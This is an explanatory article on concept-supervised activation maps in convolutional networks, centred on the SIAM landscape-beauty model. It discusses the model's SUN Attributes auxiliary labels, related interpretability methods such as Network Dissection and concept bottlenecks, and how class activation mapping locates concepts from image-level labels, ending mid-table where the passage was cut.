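# Concept-Supervised Activation Maps in Convolutional Networks

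## Feature maps, concepts and the idea of labelling a channel

A convolutional neural network is a program that analyses images by passing them through a series of layers, each of which turns the grids of numbers it receives into new grids. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules of the layers by adjusting millions of weights until the output agrees with known examples, such as bird photographs labelled with the right species. The resulting networks are often accurate, but the numbers inside them have no obvious meaning to a person. Concept supervision is one attempt to tie these numbers to concepts, which are properties that people can name and label in images. The designers pick a late layer, assign a concept to each grid before training, such as "road" to one and "rugged" to another, and train the network until each grid responds to its own concept.

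One example is ScenicOrNot, a project that collects outdoor photographs of the United Kingdom and crowdsources a beauty score for each one. In *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*, Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019) trained a network to predict that score from 33 landscape concepts, including "ocean", "rugged" and "transport". The concepts explain the predicted score, because a user can see which ones raised or lowered it and roughly where in the picture the network found them.

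### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of filters. Each filter is a small block of weights, often three cells wide and three high, with separate weights for each incoming grid. The layer places the filter over one spot, multiplies every number under it by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and writes the total into one cell of a new grid. Then it shifts the filter and repeats the calculation with the same weights until the new grid is full. Many networks also replace negative totals with zero. Each filter gives the layer one output, called a channel, and the grid that a channel produces for one image is its activation map, or feature map. Much of the literature uses "filter" or "unit" to mean the channel.

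Because the same weights apply everywhere, an activation map keeps the rough layout of the photograph, with the sky in its upper cells and the ground in its lower ones. The map is coarse, though. In the landscape network of Marcos and colleagues, a 500×500-pixel photograph produces maps of 15×15 cells. Each cell also depends on far more of the photograph than the square it covers. The part of the input image that can affect a cell is the cell's receptive field. With a 3×3 filter, a cell in the first layer has a receptive field of nine pixels. A cell in a second such layer combines nine first-layer cells whose patches overlap, so its receptive field is 25 pixels, and the field keeps growing with depth. Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, expect abstract concepts such as "car" or "house" to appear near the final layers, where receptive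 fields are large.

A filter can also be a single cell wide. Such a 1×1 convolution ignores the neighbouring cells and computes one weighted sum of the channels, the same sum in every cell:

$$M_c(i,j) = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,A_k(i,j)$$

Here $A_k(i,j)$ is the value of incoming channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $w_{ck}$ is the weight of that channel for the new channel $c$, and $b_c$ is the bias. Suppose three incoming channels have the values 2, 0 and 1 in some cell, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 3, and the bias is −1. The new channel then has the value 3 in that cell. The grid stays the same size and only the number of channels changes. *Semantic Bottlenecks* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) uses this operation to reduce the 4,096 channels of a street-scene network to 70, one for each chosen concept.

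A map has many cells, while a label such as "there is a road in this photograph" is a single fact. Pooling bridges the two by summarising many cells in one number. Global average pooling replaces a whole activation map by the mean of its values, which discards position. The resulting number can be of any size, so for a yes-or-no question the network treats it as a logit, a score that the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88 and a logit of −2 about 0.12. All of these pieces appear in the formula with which Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, estimate the probability that image $x$ contains a concept:

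$$P = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\,\bar{A}_k(x)\Big)$$

where $\bar{A}_k(x)$ is the mean of the activation map of channel $k$.

### Why ordinary channels are hard to read

The channels of a trained network do not each stand for one concept, so naming every channel would not fully explain the network. Fong and Vedaldi studied this in AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier, using Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For each concept, they compared the best single channel of a layer with a weighted combination of all the layer's channels. In the last convolutional layer, the combination did as well or better for 88.1% of concepts at detecting the concept in an image, and for 75.7% at outlining it.

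A combination of channels should have some advantage over a single channel, which is only a combination in which every other weight is zero, but for some colours the combination performed up to four times as well as the best channel. For most kinds of concept, detection kept improving until the combination used about 50 of the layer's 256 channels, although about 15 were nearly enough for scenes. The single channel was better at detection for 133 concepts, but this does not suggest that many channels capture a concept cleanly on their own. Of those concepts, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, so the combination's weights had probably overfitted.

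A single channel can also respond to several concepts. Channel 66 of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, for example, responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Some sharing is inevitable, as Fong and Vedaldi observe, because a network has far fewer channels than there are things to recognise. But having too few channels would not by itself explain why, in nearly every layer, a substantial portion of channels were the best match for no concept while others were the best match for many. This is easy to miss because researchers usually interpret a channel by looking at the few images that activate it most. Across the full range of dog photographs, the best single channel for "dog" often marked no part of the dog.

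Single channels can be meaningful. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) took a layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes and applied a random rotation to its 256 channels, so that every new channel was a blend of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it so that the predictions stay the same. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched a single channel fell by 80%. This drop shows that training gathers some concepts onto single channels. The task does not require it to, since the rotated network is just as accurate, so a designer who wants readable channels cannot count on accuracy to provide them.

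Some researchers name the channels after training, some push filters towards object parts without labels, and others choose each channel's meaning beforehand and train the channel to match it.

### Naming channels after training

Network Dissection is a post hoc method for naming channels, meaning that it explains a trained network without changing it. Bau and colleagues start with images in which people have marked concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. They run the images through the network and record every activation map. They name each channel after the concept whose marked regions best overlap the channel's strongest activations, if the overlap is large enough. Raters judged the names for AlexNet channels that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only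 37% of the automatic names.

The procedure gives a channel only its top-ranking name, even if the channel detects several concepts, and it cannot name a concept that is missing from Broden. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) also objects that only about a quarter of the dataset's concepts match any channel, and that a match does not establish that the network uses the channel for that concept. Testing this would require removing the channel and seeing what changes.

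Interpretable basis decomposition gives up the demand that a concept should sit on one channel. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, consider classifiers whose last step is a weighted sum of pooled channels, so that each class $k$ has a list of weights $w_k$, one per channel. For each of 660 objects and object parts they learn another list of weights, $q_c$, that picks out the concept $c$ from the channels. They then rewrite the class in terms of the concepts:

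$$w_k = s_1 q_{c_1} + \dots + s_n q_{c_n} + r$$

The coefficients $s$ are positive, and the method adds concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the residual $r$. Multiplying both sides by the pooled activations of an image splits the class score into a contribution from each concept and a contribution from the residual. Each $q_c$ can also be applied cell by cell as a 1×1 convolution, which produces a map for each concept. For one photograph that the network classified as a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8%, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, while the residual contributed 40.2%. For a topiary garden, the residual contributed 45.97%. These are individual examples, not averages. Including the residual keeps the explanation faithful to the network, but close to half of a class score may not be attributed to any named concept.

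### Pushing filters towards object parts

Post hoc methods interpret a network's channels without changing them. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead change the training by adding a loss, a penalty that training reduces, for each filter in the late convolutional layers. The loss encourages each filter to respond to one category of image and one part of the object, such as an animal's head. The method assumes, as *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) explains, that a filter that fires in many different regions of a map is more likely to describe a colour or an edge than a part. Nobody labels the parts in the images, and training determines which part each filter responds to.

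This does not name the maps, and Marcos and colleagues object that someone must still inspect a substantial part of the dataset to learn what each one represents. The maps can also represent only parts of the objects in the training classes. Varshneya and colleagues loosened this restriction by training groups of filters to be active in the same regions, whatever the concept. In a test with coloured squares, circles and triangles, they trained a small network only to detect whether a square was present. With their penalties, the filters in its second layer matched 14 of the 15 possible concepts of shape, colour and coloured shape, compared with 10 under ordinary regularisation. However, they had to run Network Dissection's matching procedure on the trained filters to find these matches, so the filters still had to be named after training.

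### Fixing the meanings first

The remaining approach starts from the names and comes from work on zero-shot learning, in which a system must recognise classes for which it has no training images. A person who has never seen a zebra can still identify one from a description, and Lampert et al. (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, applied the same idea to a classifier. They assembled more than 30,000 animal photographs from 50 classes and used a table that rates how strongly people associate 85 attributes (that literature's word for concepts) with each class. The row for "zebra" has a one for "has stripes" and a zero for "has paws".

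Direct Attribute Prediction grew out of this, and Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2013) present its journal version in *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories*. One function, $f$, predicts an image's attributes, with a separate classifier for each, and a second, $g$, returns the class that best fits them, so the prediction for an image $x$ is $g(f(x))$. Adding a new animal requires one new row in the table and no photographs. Lampert et al. also pointed out that the attribute classifiers can learn from image datasets unrelated to the task, because an attribute such as stripes is the same in any dataset. The weakness of this separation is that classifiers trained without regard to the final classes may predict the attributes well but the classes poorly.

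Marcos and colleagues borrowed the two-function structure, which was not originally meant for interpretability, because it makes the final result depend only on concepts that people have named. In their version, people no longer write $g$ as a table. Instead, the network learns from the ScenicOrNot scores how much each concept matters. The function $f$ produces a concept map for each concept, which is an activation map whose channel has a meaning fixed in advance. They also allow no residual, so the prediction cannot use any information that is missing from the maps.

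*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) introduced the name now used for the general form of this idea. A concept bottleneck model first computes a vector of $k$ concept scores from the image, then computes its prediction from those scores alone. (The paper writes this as $f(g(x))$, with the two letters swapped relative to the notation here.) A network that predicts concepts alongside its main answer is not a bottleneck model, because changing a concept score would not change the answer. In a bottleneck model, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that score, and the predicted severity of arthritis may change. Building such a model only requires resizing a layer to $k$ neurons and adding a loss that trains each neuron to match its concept.

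The results of Koh and colleagues also bear on whether it is worth fixing the meanings first. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 concepts such as wing colour. When they predicted the concepts from weighted sums of neurons in an ordinary trained network, 9.3% of the predicted labels were wrong, compared with between 3.1% and 3.4% for the bottleneck models. The concept labels were crude, however. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled black-winged. This is a class-level label, whereas an instance-level label describes a single image. The bottleneck models were less accurate at identifying the species. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, a bottleneck model with both halves trained together 19.9%, and one with the halves trained separately about 24%. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts, the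 bottleneck models had slightly lower error than the ordinary network.

Training both halves of the model together lets it adjust its concepts to suit the final task, which improves accuracy but may make the concepts less meaningful. A concept channel can then carry information about the final task beyond the concept, a fault known as leakage. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still defines concept bottleneck models as a concept predictor followed by a target predictor, and lists leakage among their known problems.

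Most concept bottleneck models also differ from the landscape network in that they supervise a vector of scores and usually produce no map. A birdwatcher who sees a high score for black wings cannot tell from the vector whether the score came from the wing, the head or the branch.

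## Training the channels on a separate labelled dataset

The landscape network of Marcos and colleagues, called SIAM after the title of their paper, learns to draw a map for each concept from image-level labels, which record whether a concept is in a photograph but not where. Nobody has to outline the concepts in the training photographs. The labels come from an auxiliary dataset, so no training photograph has both concept labels and a beauty score. This saves labelling work, because other researchers had already collected the concept labels, but it makes the meaning of every map depend on photographs gathered for a different purpose.

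### From a photograph to 33 probabilities

The first half of SIAM, the function $f$, is a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. It turns each photograph into 33 maps of 15×15 cells, one per concept. In *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, a follow-up with the same kind of concept block, Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020) start from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They remove the network's last layer and add a 1×1 convolution that turns the remaining 2,048 activation maps into one map per concept, so each concept has its own 2,048 weights.

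SIAM keeps only the central 11×11 cells of each map, to reduce distortions near the border. That leaves 121 of the 225 cells, although these still depend on the outer parts of the photograph through their large receptive fields. The mean of the 121 values is the logit $z_c$ of concept $c$, and the sigmoid turns it into the predicted probability $p_c$:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{121}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad p_c = \sigma(z_c)$$

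Training compares $p_c$ with the label $y_c$, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, using a loss called binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{SUN} = -\frac{1}{33}\sum_c \big[\,y_c \log p_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-p_c)\,\big]$$

If the cells of the "road" map have a mean of 1.2, the probability is 0.77. This concept then adds 0.26 to the sum if the photograph contains a road and 1.46 if it does not. The equation in the SIAM paper lacks the minus sign, which must be a slip. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so without it the loss would be lowest when the network was confidently wrong, and training would push the network towards confident errors.

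The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_c$ is $(p_c - y_c)/33$, so training raises the mean of a concept's map when the concept is present and lowers it when the concept is absent. The gradient is largest when the prediction is furthest from the label. The loss contains no information about position, but the maps still come to show roughly where a concept lies, because the mean can only rise if cells rise, and the cells whose receptive fields cover the concept are the most useful ones to raise.

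### Where the concept labels come from

The labels come from SUN Attributes, a set of 14,340 photographs that Patterson, Xu and colleagues (2014) describe in *The SUN Attribute Database*. They obtained most of the concepts from crowd workers, who each saw two small groups of scenes and listed properties that only one group had. After more than 6,000 rounds, the researchers merged near-synonyms such as "dirt" and "soil" and added a few properties of spatial layout from earlier work. This produced 102 concepts: 38 materials, 11 surface properties, 36 functions or activities and 17 properties of layout.

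Patterson and colleagues left out aesthetic properties, which happens to suit SIAM, since explaining a beauty score by a concept such as "pretty" would be circular. They kept some judgements, including "stressful". They also left out the presence of objects, such as castles and trams, because object recognition was already well studied.

The labelled dataset has 20 photographs from each of 717 scene categories. Workers looked at 48 photographs at a time and clicked on those that matched a given concept. About 800 workers did the first pass, and 38 trusted workers then labelled the whole set twice more, so each photograph has three votes per concept. Materials, surface properties and layout had to be present in the photograph, but an activity only had to be likely in such a place. An empty mountain path can therefore count as "hiking", and SIAM's "hiking" map need not contain any hikers.

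Marcos and colleagues picked 33 of the 102 concepts as relevant to landscapes. They used 11,414 of the photographs for training, 1,497 for validation and 1,429 for testing. For the final task they took 200,000 ScenicOrNot photographs, each with at least three ratings between 1 and 10, and divided them into 150,000 for training, 20,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing.

### Training on two datasets at once

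Training has two stages. In the first, the network sees only SUN photographs and learns the concepts. In the second, it receives photographs from both datasets in alternation, and each photograph trains only the loss for which it has a label. With a SUN photograph, the network computes $L_{SUN}$ and updates the concept block $f$. With a ScenicOrNot photograph, the maps continue into the second half of the network, $g$, which multiplies each map by a learned spatial template and adds up the results to predict a beauty score $\hat{s}$. The loss is then the squared difference from the crowd's average score $s$:

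$$L_{SoN} = (\hat{s} - s)^2$$

This loss updates both $g$ and $f$. The ScenicOrNot scores therefore help to shape the concept maps too, even though nobody labelled concepts in those photographs. Over the whole second stage, the network minimises

$$L = L_{SUN} + 0.1\,L_{SoN}$$

Marcos and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 to stop the network from improving its beauty scores by making its concepts less accurate. The factor favours the concepts by less than ten to one, because the two losses have different scales. A typical error of one point on the ten-point scale makes $L_{SoN}$ about 1, which adds about 0.1 to the total. Only 8% of all labels in SUN Attributes are positive, and a network that always predicted 8% would have a concept loss of about 0.28. If the 33 chosen concepts are about as rare as the rest, the two terms have the same order of magnitude. The weight then mostly corrects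 for the difference in scale and gives the concepts moderate priority over the final task.

### How well the network performs

Three measures summarise the results. The root mean square error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual beauty scores. It is in the same units as the scores, and it penalises one large miss more than several small ones. Kendall's $\tau$ ignores the size of the scores and checks only their order. For every pair of photographs, one asks whether the network ranks the two the same way as the crowd. With $C$ pairs in agreement and $D$ pairs in disagreement, and leaving ties aside,

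$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A perfect ranking gives 1, a random one about 0 and a reversed one −1. A $\tau$ of 0.6 means that the network orders 80% of the pairs correctly.

Average precision measures how well the network detects a concept. The test photographs are sorted by the predicted probability of, say, "ocean", from highest to lowest. For each photograph that has the concept, one calculates the share of photographs up to and including that one that have it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the only three ocean photographs are in places 1, 2 and 5, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.6, and the average precision is 0.87. A random ordering scores roughly the share of all test photographs that have the concept, so chance is low for rare concepts and higher for common ones, as Patterson and colleagues point out.

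Marcos and colleagues compared SIAM with a ResNet-50 that predicts the beauty score without concepts. They also tested a version of SIAM in which they froze the concept block after the first stage and trained only $g$ on the beauty scores.

| Network | Scenicness RMSE | Scenicness τ | Average precision on SUN concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 0.987 | 0.640 | – |
| SIAM, concept block frozen | 1.24 | 0.496 | 0.331 |
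| SIAM, trained jointly | 1.01 | 0.607 | 0.418 |

When the concepts were learned only from SUN photographs, the error in judging British landscapes was about a quarter higher than the unconstrained network's. Joint training reduced the gap to 2.3%. The unconstrained network ordered 82% of pairs correctly, the jointly trained SIAM 80% and the frozen version 75%. The bird classifiers of Koh and colleagues also lost more accuracy when their two halves were trained separately.

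### What the gain in concept detection shows

The concept channels' average precision rose from 0.331 to 0.418, although one would expect the additional training to predict beauty to make them worse at detecting concepts. Marcos and colleagues conclude that the two tasks are correlated and that joint training does not harm concept detection. The second conclusion is well supported for SUN photographs. The first is harder to establish, because the second stage of training also included more SUN photographs with concept labels, which could explain the improvement. The comparison does not include a version trained for longer on SUN alone, which would have separated the two explanations.

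The follow-up gives some reason to think that extra concept training explains SIAM's improvement. Marcos and colleagues used all 102 concepts, a different second half and the same weight of 0.1. They trained the concept block for 20,000 steps on batches of ten SUN photographs, then the whole network for another 50,000 steps on batches with ten photographs from each dataset. A network trained only on the concepts reached an average precision of 0.610, and the jointly trained one reached 0.601. Because the two papers use different sets of concepts, only the direction of the change can be compared, not 0.601 with SIAM's 0.418. If training on beauty scores helped the network learn concepts, the same benefit should have appeared here. SIAM's first stage probably stopped before the network had fully learned the concepts, and the network finished learning them in the second stage.

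Average precision also does not fully test what a map represents, because it depends only on how the map's means rank the SUN photographs. A map could have a high mean for photographs with roads even if its highest values were on the sky. The concept loss does not constrain how the 121 values are distributed around their mean, but the second half of the network uses all of them. The network could therefore encode other information about beauty in a map while the map's mean still tracks the concept. This leakage would not lower the average precision.

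The improvement in the beauty scores is ambiguous for the same reason. During joint training, the concept block may have learned what roads and rugged ground look like in British photographs, which would make the maps more faithful. It may also have learned to encode information that helps predict beauty in some maps, regardless of the concepts those maps are meant to show. ScenicOrNot photographs have no concept labels, so only the weights shared with the SUN task constrain their maps. Results on SUN photographs cannot distinguish these possibilities, so Marcos and colleagues also had people label the concepts in 90 ScenicOrNot photographs for a separate test.

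### Choosing the auxiliary dataset

A separate dataset also lets designers use the same concept block for several final tasks and compare what each task relies on. But the network can explain a prediction only in terms that the dataset contains. Before SIAM, *Using deep learning to quantify the beauty of outdoor places* (Seresinhe, Preis and Moat, 2017) related ScenicOrNot scores to the output of a network trained to recognise scenes. Valleys and trees were associated with high scores, but so were castles and viaducts, while large areas of grass were associated with low ones. SUN Attributes labels grass but neither castles nor viaducts. SIAM therefore underrates a vintage tram, for which it has only concepts such as "metal" and "transport", and overrates a landfill because the ground is rugged. The follow-up used all 102 concepts and still could not register graffiti on a wall.

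Coverage also depends on which concepts appear together. If every photograph of a golf course were labelled "golf" and "grass", and no other photograph contained grass, the network could use one detector for both and we could not tell from the labels. Patterson and colleagues checked for this, and their dataset has thousands of photographs with grass where golf could not be played. A channel that detects only grass would therefore not match the golf labels. They concede, however, that several of the vegetation concepts are too strongly correlated, because the words themselves are hard to tell apart. This is a problem for a landscape network, which needs those concepts.

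#### Errors in the labels

Patterson and colleagues graded about 600 positive and 600 negative votes and found about 93% of each reasonable. Because positive votes are so rare, wrong negative votes are almost as common as correct positive ones. If 7% of the negative votes are wrong, they make up about 6% of all votes, while correct positive votes make up about 7%. On these rounded figures, a single vote would miss nearly half of the cases in which a concept is present. Using three votes helps, and when at least two were positive, the researchers agreed with about 95% of the labels. They left photographs with exactly one positive vote out of their own experiments as too ambiguous. Any missed case that remains in the training data trains a channel to keep its map low over the concept it should detect. The effect is worst for rare concepts, since some, such as "smoke", have barely 100 positive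 photographs.

Concept labels could instead come from the same source as the photographs of the final task. The ScenicOrNot photographs come from Geograph, a British site where volunteers upload and tag pictures of the countryside. *CLIP the Landscape* (2025), a paper on predicting these tags, covers the 49 most popular. These tags would match the final task much better than the SUN labels do, but the paper warns that crowdsourced tags are often incomplete or wrong, especially for landscapes, where people differ in what they see. A missing tag may only mean that the photographer did not think of it, whereas the SUN workers had to consider every concept for every photograph.

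#### Differences between the two sets of photographs

SUN Attributes covers bathrooms, bistros and dentists' offices as well as coasts and forests, while ScenicOrNot contains outdoor photographs of Britain. A channel for "glass" or "metal" therefore learns partly from interiors, which do not appear in ScenicOrNot. The effect on SIAM is difficult to judge because it was trained with only one auxiliary dataset. The closest evidence comes from Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022). *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* compares explanations of one scene classifier based on two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. These tests used post hoc explanations, so the labelled photographs affected only the description of the network.

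The two datasets produced very different descriptions. For the class "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one dataset, but "plaything" and road with the other. Of 123 channels named with both datasets using Network Dissection, 60 received very different names, including one that was labelled pool table with ADE20k and horse with Pascal. This is probably partly because concepts occur at different rates in the two datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

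For each of 32 concepts, they also learned a list of weights over the network's features that best separated photographs with the concept from those without it, once with each dataset. Both lists usually worked well on their own data, but their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, where 1 would mean that the lists point in the same direction and 0 that they are unrelated. A SIAM channel is also a list of weights over features, although SIAM trains the features as well. Two equally accurate channels for "rock", trained on different photographs, might therefore respond to different things, and a good score on SUN would not distinguish between them. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing labelled photographs that resemble the network's own training data.

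They also question whether the available concepts are simple enough to serve as explanations. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network finds the objects first and infers the room from them. But when they trained simple classifiers for the concepts and the scene classes, all five of the main concepts used to explain "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. On a version of average precision adjusted for rarity, the median concept in Broden scored 7.6% and the median scene class 37.5%. For the bird dataset, the figures were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. These classifiers used fixed features, and Koh and colleagues cut the error on bird concepts by about two thirds when they trained the network on them, so the gap may be narrower in a concept-supervised network. The gap is still a reason to check each channel's accuracy before relying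 on its map in an explanation.

#### How many concepts a reader can use

Adding concepts improves coverage but makes the explanation longer. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They asked participants to mark which concepts were present in a photograph, then use an explanation built from those concepts to guess which of four classes a network had predicted. With 8 concepts, participants found 71.7% of those present and spent a median of 17 seconds per photograph. With 32 concepts, they found 56.8% and spent 46 seconds. They guessed the network's prediction correctly about 64% of the time regardless of the number of concepts. People who saw example photographs instead of concepts were right 60% of the time and were faster. When asked how long an explanation should be, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose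 64.

SIAM's 33 concepts are just above the researchers' resulting limit of 32, but the comparison is a little unfair. The participants had to find the concepts themselves, while SIAM displays them as maps, and Marcos and colleagues' figures show only the eight maps that contribute most to each score. The follow-up goes further, as the second half of its network learns to rely on a few groups of concepts. After training, only 27 of the 102 concepts still had a noticeable effect. An explanation can therefore be short even with a large auxiliary dataset, provided that the network selects from it.

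### Later work on landscapes and neighbourhoods

Researchers from the same group soon tried concepts tied to locations. Levering (2024), in *Landscape quality assessments using deep learning*, describes a network that predicts ScenicOrNot scores from satellite images, using classes from a European land-cover map as its concepts. The map labels every place, so concept labels are available for the same places that volunteers rated for beauty. *Geo-Information Harvesting from Social Media Data* (2022) discusses a scenicness model with similar concepts, in which urban areas lower the score and wetlands and open spaces raise it. The review notes that errors in such a model are easy to spot, for instance if it predicts mountainous land where a map shows none.

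In another study, Levering predicted the liveability of Dutch neighbourhoods from aerial photographs through five intermediate scores, for population, physical environment, safety, amenities and buildings. A Dutch government project had calculated all five for the same squares of land as the liveability score, so there was no separate dataset and no shift between the two tasks. He weighted the loss for the intermediate scores a hundred times more heavily than the loss for liveability. In four places excluded from training, his network ranked neighbourhoods slightly better than an unconstrained network, with a $\tau$ of 0.521 against 0.484, and the two explained nearly the same proportion of variance. Predicting through concepts therefore need not reduce accuracy, at least when the target is by design a combination of those concepts, as it was here.

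Levering also distinguishes concepts that a camera can see, such as buildings, from those that the network must infer, such as safety. He reports that the visible ones transfer better to new places. $\tau$ fell between familiar and unfamiliar areas by 21% for physical environment and 24% for buildings, but by 27% for population, 37% for safety and 49% for amenities. The pattern is weaker for variance explained, where physical environment lost slightly more than safety did. SUN Attributes also contains both kinds of concept, since "ocean" is visible but "hiking" is a guess about what people might do in a place, based on cues that may differ between countries.

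The auxiliary dataset is no longer necessary for predicting beauty scores alone. *Prompt-guided and multimodal landscape scenicness assessments with vision-language models* (Levering, Marcos and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the internet to give a picture and a matching text similar lists of numbers. The researchers kept CLIP fixed and trained a single weighted sum of its image features. With 500 rated photographs it reached a $\tau$ of 0.625, compared with 0.651 for a model trained on about 342 times as many. Even the full training set brought little improvement over older networks. The unconstrained networks of 2019 and 2020 reached 0.640 and 0.645, and those of Seresinhe and colleagues in 2017 reached between 0.62 and 0.65, on somewhat different test photographs. These similar scores suggest that the ratings, many of which average only a few people's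 opinions, are now the main limit.

Unlike SIAM, however, the weighted sum has no named parts to explain its score. A second method in the same study keeps some of that explanation. Volunteers wrote short descriptions of British landscapes and rated each from 1 to 10, without seeing the photographs that the model would later score. CLIP then measures how well each description fits a photograph, and the predicted score is an average of the ratings, weighted towards the best-fitting descriptions. A reader can see which descriptions produced the score. The best version used 129 descriptions from 18 volunteers and no rated photographs in training, and reached a $\tau$ of 0.485, about the same as SIAM with its concept block frozen.

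Other papers ask a general-purpose model for a rating. *Urban Visual Appeal According to ChatGPT* (2024) had GPT-4 rate street panoramas of Helsinki from 1 to 7, with a prompt that forbade any rationale. *Quantifying the human visual exposome with vision language models* used Llama 4, an openly available model, to rate photographs separately for greenness, plants and natural light, and averaged five answers for each. These ratings are effectively concept scores and require no labelled dataset, but each is a single number for the whole picture, with no map to show where the greenery was.

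## How average pooling yields location from image-level labels

SIAM's way of locating concepts without position labels comes from research on object recognition. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) showed that a network trained only to name the object in a photograph can also locate it. Image classifiers of the time often ended in several fully connected layers, which mix up positions because every output depends on every cell. Zhou and colleagues removed all but the last of these layers and put global average pooling before it. They called the technique class activation mapping, or CAM.

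### Averaging and weighting in either order

The last two steps of these networks compute the mean of each activation map $A_k$ and then, for each class $c$, a weighted sum of the means. Both steps only add and scale numbers, so they can trade places. For maps of $n$ cells, and leaving out the bias,

$$z_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_{ck}\,A_k(i,j)\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j)$$

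The bracket in the middle expression is a weighted sum within one cell. The sums for all cells form the class activation map $M_c$, whose mean is the class score. A bias would only shift every cell by the same amount.

Suppose one channel has the values 2 and 0 in two neighbouring cells, another has 0 and 4, and their weights are 3 and −1. The channel means are 1 and 2, so the class score is 3 − 2 = 1. If we add up the weighted channels in each cell first, the cells have the values 6 and −4, whose mean is also 1. These values show that the left cell counts in favour of the class and the right cell against it, which the channel means do not show.

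In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) interpret such a network as a patch classifier. It uses the same weights to score the patch of the photograph corresponding to each cell, and training compares only the mean of these scores with the label.

The networks of Zhou and colleagues average the activation maps before applying the class weights, so getting a class map requires a separate step that applies those weights to the activation maps. SIAM applies its weights first, with a 1×1 convolution, and averages afterwards, so the concept map already exists before pooling. The second half of the network uses this map to predict the beauty score, so displaying it requires no additional computation, as Marcos and colleagues point out.

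With average pooling, the score is the same whether the network pools or weights the maps first. If the network in the example took each map's maximum instead of its mean, pooling first would give 3×2 − 1×4 = 2, while weighting first would give 6. Durand, Mordan and colleagues compared the two orders in *WILDCAT*, using a similarly non-linear pooling rule. Weighting first improved classification by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points on datasets of objects, actions and indoor scenes.

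Class activation maps and concept maps also differ in what their values mean. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers use the softmax function, which turns all the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Only differences between the scores affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every cell of every class's map would change no prediction. A class map therefore tends to be strongest on whatever distinguishes the class from the others. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. SIAM uses a separate sigmoid for each concept, so a map with a mean of 0 always corresponds to a probability of 0.5, regardless of the other maps.

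Zhou and colleagues had earlier tested their features on SUN Attributes and other datasets. They kept the trained network fixed, learned new weighted sums of its pooled channels for these datasets, and found that the resulting maps still tended to highlight the most informative regions. SIAM also trains the layers underneath, and its final prediction depends on the image only through the maps.

### What the label leaves open

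The exchange of the two steps explains why a map exists, but not why its high values should fall on the right object. The image-level label alone cannot ensure this. Consider three maps of four cells each:

$$(4,0,0,0) \qquad (0,0,0,4) \qquad (1,1,1,1)$$

All three maps have a mean of 1, so they all give a predicted probability of $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. If the concept is present, the loss is 0.313 for all three, even if the concept lies only in the first cell.

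The gradient does not favour the right cell either. The derivative of the loss with respect to each cell is $(0.731 - 1)/4 = -0.067$, so training pushes all four cells up equally, whatever they show. In SIAM each mean covers 121 cells and the loss covers 33 concepts, so the derivative is smaller in magnitude, but it is still the same for every cell of a map. If training could adjust each cell of each photograph's maps independently, it would raise whole maps for present concepts and lower whole maps for absent ones.

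### Where the location comes from

The network cannot set each cell's score independently, because the same weights score every cell of every image. A small example shows how this constraint produces location. Each image has two cells, and each cell shows a tree, the sky or a road. A cell's features are one-hot, with a 1 for what the cell shows and a 0 for everything else, so its score is the weight of its content. Image A shows a tree and the sky and has the label "tree". Image B shows the sky and a road and lacks that label.

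All weights start at 0, so both images have a mean of 0 and a probability of 0.5. This probability is 0.5 too low for image A. Each of its two cells receives half of the error, so with a step size of 1, image A raises the weights of tree and sky by 0.25 each. The probability is 0.5 too high for image B, which lowers the weights of sky and road by 0.25 each.

| | Tree | Sky | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
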